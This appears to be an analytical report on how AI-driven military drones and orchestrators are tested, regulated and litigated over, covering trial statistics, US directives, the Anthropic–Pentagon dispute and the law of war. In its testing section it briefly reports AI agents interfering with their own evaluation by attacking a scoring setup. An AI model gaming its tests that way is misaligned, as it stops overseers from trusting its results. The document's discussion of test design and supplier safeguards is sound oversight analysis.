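An agent accepts any sentence, so a tester can't list all its possible commands as they could for an ordinary autopilot. Scout's order had five parts. If a commander could phrase each part in four ways, that order would have 4^5 = 1,024 versions, not counting changes in the weather or the target. Most versions would probably produce much the same plan, but nobody knows beforehand which ones would produce a different one.

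Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the manual, reduces the number of trials needed. If the light, the terrain, the radio link and the target's movement can each take three values, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen trials include every pair of values once. Those trials would probably expose a fault that always occurs in snow with a weak link. They could miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, and one trial per pair is poor evidence of how often a fault occurs.

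An LLM's output also varies because the program that runs it usually picks among the likely next words partly at random. The same order can produce a good plan one time and a bad one the next. If an agent misreads a certain order 3% of the time, a tester who tries that order ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. Developers can make the program always pick the most likely word, but the camera images and messages the model receives will still differ between missions.

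Test results describe one version of a model, so they may not hold after an update. Retraining can change the model's answers even when developers reuse the same data. A company that gets its LLM through a supplier's service may receive a new version it did not ask for.

The hardest part of testing is probably predicting what an enemy will do. A fault that occurs by chance once in 1,000 flights hardly matters, but if a particular pattern of paint causes it, an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck. Failure rates measured on a peacetime test range do not account for this. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to try to deceive the system and corrupt its data, but an enemy may use tricks the testers did not think of.

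Agents may interfere with the test, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. A good score is weak evidence if the agent could access the scoring program, so testers need to keep the two separate and read the records of how the agent got its result.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

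(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Scout's one successful demonstration is compatible with nearly any failure rate, because even a system that failed 95% of the time would pass one trial in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 470 in total.

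A sufficiently reliable system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers who want to avoid rejecting such systems have to plan many more trials and accept a few failures.

The formula also requires the trials to be independent. If testers fly 30 batches of ten, and all the flights in a batch succeed or fail together because they share the same weather and target, the testers effectively have 30 trials. The bound is then 9.5%, almost ten times the bound for 300 independent flights.

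A bound on the failure rate applies only under the conditions of the test. Three hundred attacks without a failure on tanks in an empty field put no limit on the failure rate in a town. An army that wanted a bound of 1% for fields, forests and towns separately would need about 900 trials. It would have to repeat them for each new version of the model, unless it could show that the change didn't matter. To do this within its 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, the Pentagon would have to run about 30 trials a day.

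Armies are unlikely to destroy hundreds of targets to test every update to a system. A more practical approach is to run most trials in simulation and use a smaller number of live trials to check the simulation's predictions. Live trials are also less dangerous with uncrewed machines, because a crash need not kill anyone. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon account for this lower risk in its test safety policies to make testing more efficient.

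### The Air Force's combat aircraft trials

The US Air Force is publicly testing two semi-autonomous uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. The trials are a good example of how testers move through the stages, though there is no public evidence that an LLM runs on either aircraft.

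On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport owned by General Atomics in the California desert. *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), which the company released the same day, confirmed the accident and reported no injuries. General Atomics paused flight tests. Its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), published on 21 May, reports that the aircraft was a total loss and attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights resumed after a joint review with the Air Force.

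This account comes from the manufacturer, which benefits if the cause is simple and the repair quick, but the Air Force's part in the review makes it more credible. The statement does not explain how the error got through earlier tests. The error had nothing to do with choosing targets. Engineers had a much easier problem here than testing whether an agent will recognise a school, because they have built autopilots for decades and can weigh an aircraft before it takes off.

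The YFQ-44A was the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to undergo a live-fire test. Testers first flew it with inert missiles attached to collect handling data, then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in July the aircraft fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The target was virtual, so the launch could show that the aircraft, link and missile worked together, but not that the aircraft could find or identify a real opponent. The Air Force says a human operator will always decide whether to release a weapon.

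The Air Force had already awarded both companies production contracts in June. The YFQ-42A's own missile launch became public on 2 December in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026). A single clean launch for each type would belong in the first row of the table above, though the Air Force may have more data than it has released.

Operational testing also began before the aircraft were finished. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes several days of flights from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. An experimental unit refuelled the YFQ-44As, loaded them with inert missiles and launched them again, while the Air Force's operational testers collected data. Unlike a software test, an exercise like this can show whether ordinary crews can keep the aircraft flying from a remote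 base.

In October, in the trial closest to the subject of AI agents, an F-22 pilot gave one YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions in flight, and software on the aircraft worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Scout's demonstration divided the work between person and software in the same way. Singsit (2026) also covered the flight in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The Air Force does not appear to have published how many instructions the pilot gave or how often the software misread one. It wants 500 of these aircraft ready for combat by 2032.

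### The Pentagon's independent test office

Each American military service tests its own weapons and may be tempted to overlook problems in a programme it wants. Congress therefore created an independent office in 1983, after scandals such as rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. Its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the services' operational tests and their live-fire tests of a weapon's lethality and ability to survive attack. The director reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

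In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Military Times counted 82 civilians in the office before the cuts, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled.

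The office has since recovered some of its posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives figures that add up to 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. They add up to only 89 for May 2025, so they may leave some posts out. The cyber team was back to nine of its ten posts, but the land warfare team, which would presumably oversee vehicles like Scout's, had five instead of 19. DOT&E has had a Senate-confirmed director, Amy Henninger, since 23 March 2026.

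With fewer staff, the office oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number fell partly because programmes ended or merged and partly because officials decided that some no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. Testers need that expertise to judge whether a drone can cope with jamming.

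Many AI weapons may never reach DOT&E's oversight list. The Pentagon has a fast route for new technology called the middle tier of acquisition, and in February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on it, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services could use fast routes to avoid tests. DOT&E also issued the manual that excludes LLMs, so it would have to write the missing procedures after losing much of its staff.

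By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official says the reason is that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for future reports, but the old ones had been public for years, and any serious adversary will have kept copies.

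In August, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released a letter in which members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They pointed out that the 2026 defence act requires the department to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. In June, the testing office was still analysing how many people it needs.

### Weapon reviews and retrained models

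Lawyers also use test results in weapon reviews, which assess whether a state can lawfully use a new weapon. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to conduct these reviews. The United States has not joined it but reviews weapons under its own policy. Most states don't publish their reviews and aren't required to.

Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. The answers for an artillery shell depend on physical properties that stay much the same for years, but for a drone that selects its own targets they depend on how often and where its model mistakes a tractor for a military truck. The reviewers therefore need separate error rates for fields, forests and towns. They might then approve the drone for use against armoured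 vehicles in open country but forbid its use in cities.

Lawyers reviewing a system can also miss its most important part if they examine only the drone and not the orchestrator that picks its targets.

The treaty does not define when retraining turns an approved weapon into a new one. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to specify which tests to repeat as a model changes, and programme managers to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. These requirements cover testing, but not when to repeat the legal review. A sensible rule would be to repeat it whenever a change could affect a fact that the lawyers relied on.

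| Change | What to test again | Whether to repeat the review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's map gets clearer symbols | The display and the approval step | Probably not |
| Developers retrain a vision model on more pictures of snow | Recognition in every approved setting | If error rates get worse anywhere |
| Developers shrink the model for a cheaper computer | Recognition on that computer | If error rates get worse anywhere |
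| Pick-up trucks join the list of targets | Recognition among civilian pick-ups | Yes |
| A new LLM replaces the orchestrator's old one | The whole system, including how it interprets orders | Yes, in most cases |
| Strikes go ahead unless a person vetoes them | Operators under a realistic workload | Yes |

Repeating the old tests matters even when an update improves a model's average performance. Training on more pictures of snow might help a model find more targets in winter but cause more false alarms in towns. Lawful targets are rare there, so most of the model's flags could then be wrong. A test in snow would not reveal these false alarms.

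Drones that keep learning in the field, as Scaleout proposes, would need new tests every time they merged their changes. No army could run 300 trials that often. An army could still let the drones collect pictures during missions, but install a retrained model only after testers have checked it. The drones would adapt more slowly, but they would attack only with a model that had passed the tests.

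## Limits set by military policy and by AI suppliers

A weapon review determines whether troops can use a weapon lawfully. Governments may set stricter limits than the law does, and the companies that supply AI models may add their own. In the United States, both sets of limits came under pressure in 2026.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase in the 2023 edition without explaining it.

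The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper, which called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. It also treats judgment as broader than control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without steering it or approving each shot. This approach makes sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. But the phrase sets no minimum level of judgment, so its meaning depends largely on the officials who review each weapon.

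Other requirements are more concrete. The operator's screen must show which actions the person performs and which the system performs, and there must be clear steps for switching functions off. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. This would be hard to achieve with an orchestrator built on an LLM, since nobody can fully reconstruct how an LLM reached a result. However, the word "appropriate" qualifies this requirement too, so reviewers might accept a good log of the agent's inputs and outputs.

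The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it gives no number for what is acceptable.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

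A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Replacing an orchestrator's LLM could be such a change. If so, the Pentagon would have to complete two senior reviews to put the new model into a weapon, which would be hard to do within its 30-day target for adopting commercial models.

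Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer might.

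The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The requirements for human judgment and testing still apply after a waiver, but the three officials don't check that they have been met. The Harvard clinic criticised the lack of transparency about reviews. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers, and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

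It is hard to tell how much effect the review has in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the Pentagon had waived the requirement.

### Whether an orchestrator would need senior review

Suppose an army wants an orchestrator that assigns drones to a target the commander describes in words. Whether the orchestrator needs senior review depends mainly on who selects the target. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

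| Order to the orchestrator | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the truck an officer has marked on the screen | The officer | No |
| Find military trucks and wait for an officer to confirm each one | The officer | No |
| Destroy the blue truck by the airfield, which the officer has seen | The officer, if no other truck fits | Probably not |
| Destroy the blue truck by the airfield, when the officer has no particular truck in mind | The software | Yes |
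| Destroy any military truck in this area | The software | Yes |
| Shoot down drones that attack an uncrewed convoy, under an officer's supervision | The software | No, because defending uncrewed vehicles is exempt |

The hardest case is the blue truck that an officer has seen, because the software still has to find it again from a description. The directive addresses a similar problem with homing missiles that lock on after launch. It classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. By analogy, the description would be good enough if planners had checked that only one truck near the airfield was blue, but not if the search spread to the next town.

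The army also could not avoid the review by classifying the orchestrator as planning software and the drones as semi-autonomous, because only a person, not the orchestrator, counts as an operator.

An orchestrator could accept every order in the table, and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't cover a weapon that is also meant to work autonomously. For instance, an army that intended to use Scout's drones with only an area limit would need senior approval for the system.

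The word "intended" leaves a gap, however. An army could avoid the review by declaring that it will use the orchestrator only against targets that officers have selected. Regional commanders would then need specific approval before using it in any other way. But a tired officer might switch an LLM to an autonomous mode just by writing a vaguer instruction, whereas older weapons usually require changing a setting. A simple safeguard would be a separate program that rejects any strike order unless a person has marked the target.

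Companies can demonstrate an autonomous strike, as Scout may have done, before any senior official has to approve the weapon, because tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, and formal development begins only after a design review or a similar milestone. But a prototype counts as fielded once troops use it in operations.

### Whether the directive has changed in 2026

The 2023 edition of the directive still appears to be in force, but a revision is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition, though it doesn't publish every document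 of this kind. The law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

The memorandum gives little indication of what will change. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum acknowledges a need for oversight of autonomous weapons and calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". An orchestrator that attacks only on a commander's order would respect the chain of command even if it chose every target. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions and warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

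In April the US military approved an unpublished revision of its targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg obtained. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg story, reports that a new chapter predicts a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

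A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, because the chapter describes the future and the official described the present. Neither changes the directive, which has never required a human in the loop. But if officials adopted the doctrine's vision, they could come to interpret the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" as monitoring, without any change to its text.

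### British and Chinese policy

Britain has reportedly debated dropping its rule that people always choose the targets. There is less public evidence for this than for the American changes. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news story on 72news.ru about the American doctrine, ends with one line citing a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. That suggests the government is considering a change, but not that it has decided on one.

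Dropping the rule would bring Britain closer to the United States. The rule would prevent a British officer from ordering drones to destroy any military truck they find in an area, which an American officer could do once the system had passed senior review. If Britain dropped the rule without creating a comparable review, its policy would become looser than the American one.

China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons while defining them narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of "unacceptable" weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control for the whole task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, an army could exempt an orchestrator by giving it a working stop button. The paper is a negotiating position, so it may reveal little about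 the rules Chinese commanders follow.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute, mostly from uncontested facts. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". With those limits in place, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

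In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

Anthropic's main objection to autonomous warfare, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued, was that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that mistakes could be grave. The company also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. Amodei said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it replace Claude if it preferred another supplier.

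The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. This is a real concern, because phrases like "lethal autonomous warfare" are open to interpretation. An officer planning a drone attack might not know whether the supplier would consider it a breach, and would not want to have to ask during a battle.

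Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect national security systems against sabotage by foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused, and that afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth issued a formal determination. The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

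### The litigation

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March in a preliminary decision. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court, which weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

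Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. The statute in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she did not think this described a company openly enforcing its contract. She also thought the government's conduct didn't fit its stated fear, because Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a risk, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

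The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute it applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" insistence on its own limits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

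The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused. One refusal involved the CDC, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. But a commander could reasonably care more about the refusal than about the later fix.

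The two rulings conflict only in part, because the statutes differ and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. They differ on free speech and due process, where the Washington court rejected Anthropic's claims. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't ban Claude from the whole federal government.

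On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

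Even at its strictest, Anthropic's limit allowed its models to be used for most of the kill chain. It prohibited autonomous warfare but allowed intelligence analysis for strikes that people approve, the kind of work Claude reportedly did in the war with Iran. The company also submitted a pitch to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest during the dispute, so it presumably didn't object to every use of its models with armed drones.

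### OpenAI's agreement and the cloud

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon restricts the use of its models for directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI supports this limit by deploying the models only in the cloud. They run in data centres, not on drones or vehicles, so a drone that has lost its radio link can't be using an OpenAI model when it attacks.

This keeps the models out of the last seconds of a strike, when a drone has to work by itself, but not out of the kill chain. For example, an OpenAI model in a data centre could process intercepted messages, classify a certain truck as carrying shells and rank it first on a list of targets. An officer could then approve the strike, and a drone running another company's vision model could carry it out. The OpenAI model would not have directed an autonomous weapon, but the strike would have depended on its classification of the truck.

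An orchestrator can also run in the cloud, as the top layer of Scout's Fury can. That layer needs a link to the drones only while it assigns their tasks. For example, a cloud model could interpret "destroy the blue truck", choose a search area and send three drones to find a match. If the enemy then jammed the radio, the on-board models could finish the attack, and the cloud model would have directed an autonomous weapon while running only in a data centre.

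The computer's distance from the target does little to stop the cloud model from directing the strike. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres during a two-second delay, and a drone that is already tracking the truck can correct for that. The agreement itself, or software that blocks the request, would stop the model.

The limit's effect therefore depends on its wording. A flat ban on directing autonomous weapons would cover the search for the blue truck. A clause that applied only where Pentagon policy requires human control would be much weaker, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

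Running the model in the cloud, rather than handing it to the customer, would let OpenAI update its safeguards, block a type of request or end access, if it can do so in the government's cloud. OpenAI would not have this control over its open-source technology, which is part of the bids it supports in the drone swarm contest.

### Why supplier terms depend on access

Anthropic's experience shows that a supplier may have little control even when its model stays in the cloud. The commercial version of Claude has three protections: training that shapes the model's behavior, software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and a usage policy that users must accept.

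Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon also obtained Claude through other companies' platforms, and it was those companies that agreed to the terms. If an officer had used Claude to direct an autonomous attack, Anthropic might have learned of it only from news reports. It could then have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next version, but it could not have stopped the attack.

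A contract can still matter without technical enforcement. Large organisations employ lawyers to keep them within their agreements, and the Pentagon would probably not have fought so hard over two restrictions if it could ignore them. But a contract restrains only customers who have signed it and fear the consequences of breaking it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on a drone even if the developer blocks them from its website.

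Training is a partial exception, because refusals trained into a model are copied along with its parameters and last at least until somebody retrains it. But the Washington court counted this kind of limit as manipulation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could reach other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Suppliers therefore risk exclusion for building limits into a model, even though they can't enforce limits that are only in the contract.

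Trump's June memorandum would weaken suppliers further. It calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company can block the use of a military AI system or disable, degrade or materially change it. *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that the White House described this as a ban on such actions "without prior approval". The clauses would protect troops from a supplier switching off an orchestrator during an attack. But they would also prevent OpenAI from using safeguards to block prohibited requests, unless the Pentagon approved those safeguards in advance. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

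A supplier with full control of its service can still fail to recognise who is using it. Anthropic reportedly said in September 2026 that Russian developers had used AI to write software for attack drones. If that account is right, it illustrates a limit of every usage policy, which is that developers can hide what their code is for. Much of the code for following a vehicle in a video is the same for a sports camera and a weapon, so a developer can obtain it through ordinary requests. The supplier can close the account once it discovers the deception, but the finished code will still work without the model.

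## International law and the treaty talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law applies to every army that goes to war, even if its government changes its policy on autonomous weapons or a supplier changes its terms. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so commanders and lawyers have to apply rules that states wrote with human soldiers in mind. Governments have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether to add new rules.

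### Applying the law to a described vehicle

Suppose a commander learns that a blue truck is carrying shells to the front and orders an AI agent to search a road for the truck and destroy it. The table shows what distinction, proportionality and precaution each require of the people responsible for the attack.

| Duty | Question about the truck | Who has to answer it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this the truck with the shells, or another blue truck? | The commander and intelligence staff, and any operator who sees the picture | Before the order, and again when a drone finds a truck |
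| Proportionality | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the value of destroying the shells? | The commander, who knows how much the shells matter | Before launch, for every place the truck might be, and again if the situation changes |
| Precaution | What else can people feasibly check or do to spare civilians? | Everyone who plans or decides on the attack | Until nobody can stop the weapon |

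The words "blue truck" serve here as a target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. For older weapons, engineers write the profile in advance and lawyers can examine it. An LLM orchestrator may write part of the profile during the mission, for instance by changing "blue truck" to "large blue vehicle with a covered back". The commander needs to see the new wording to judge whether it distinguishes the ammunition truck from everything else on the road.

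Attackers may also be unsure whether a civilian-looking truck is carrying shells. In case of doubt, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires them to presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. A vision model's score of 0.8 is little help, because it measures how closely the picture resembles a truck, not how likely the truck is to contain shells.

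Proportionality is hard to judge because the commander doesn't know where the drone will find the truck. For example, the drone might be equally likely to find it in any of ten places, one of them beside a bus stop where a strike would kill 20 people. If strikes elsewhere would kill no one, the expected toll is two deaths, which a commander might accept to stop a large delivery of shells. But if 20 deaths would be excessive, a strike beside the bus stop would be unlawful even if the average is acceptable. To meet the ICRC's standard that every possible strike be lawful, the commander could exclude the bus stop from the search area or require a person's approval for strikes there.

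The 1977 treaty also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. For this to become apparent, a person has to be watching, unless the software can detect the problem and stop by itself. If the drone has a working video link, a person can feasibly check the video, and a commander would struggle to justify not doing so. If the enemy has jammed the link, the question is whether the commander should have expected jamming and chosen a different weapon or a smaller area. Artillery crews can't recall a shell after firing it either, but they choose where it will land.

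### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

Suppose the drone finds a farmer's blue truck first and kills the driver. The commander could be guilty of a war crime if they meant to hit civilians or knew the attack would do so. An operator who saw children in the truck and approved the strike anyway would be responsible for that decision. A developer who knowingly helped with a crime could share criminal responsibility, but a programmer who carelessly mislabelled training pictures would not have committed a war crime. Victims might sue the company, though their chances would depend on national law.

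A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces. It can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no court could convict an individual.

Critics see an accountability gap. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once an enemy jams a drone, people can be held responsible only for what they did before launch, and they never saw the actual target. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their weapon kills someone unforeseeably. He also describes the reply that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for the results and for the precautions taken beforehand.

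The reply is convincing when the commander knew of a serious risk. A commander who sends drones after "any blue truck" on a road full of delivery vans can't blame the software. The reply is weaker when everyone behaved reasonably, but that problem existed before AI, since a pilot who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a truck hasn't committed a war crime either.

AI agents make it harder to assign criminal responsibility in two ways. First, they spread a decision among people who can each blame someone else. The analyst relies on the agent's summary, the commander on the analyst, and the operator on the commander's order, while the developer does not know about the mission. Second, their errors can be predicted in total but not individually. If tests show that 2% of strikes hit civilian vehicles, a commander who orders 500 strikes can expect about ten such errors but cannot foresee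 which strikes will cause them. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander's awareness fits that standard fairly well for the whole campaign but not for any single strike, and no court appears to have decided whether to apply it to the campaign or to each strike.

State responsibility fills part of this gap, but only if the state admits what happened or someone can prove it. Months after the missile strike on the school in Minab, the United States had not directly accepted blame.

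Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states and liability for the companies that build these weapons. He criticises the Geneva experts' September report for giving companies no responsibility. The company that turns a model into a weapon seems a better candidate for liability than the model's original developer, who may not know that the weapon exists.

### What the experts agreed in September

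The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", roughly a list of what a possible treaty could contain, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that their chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

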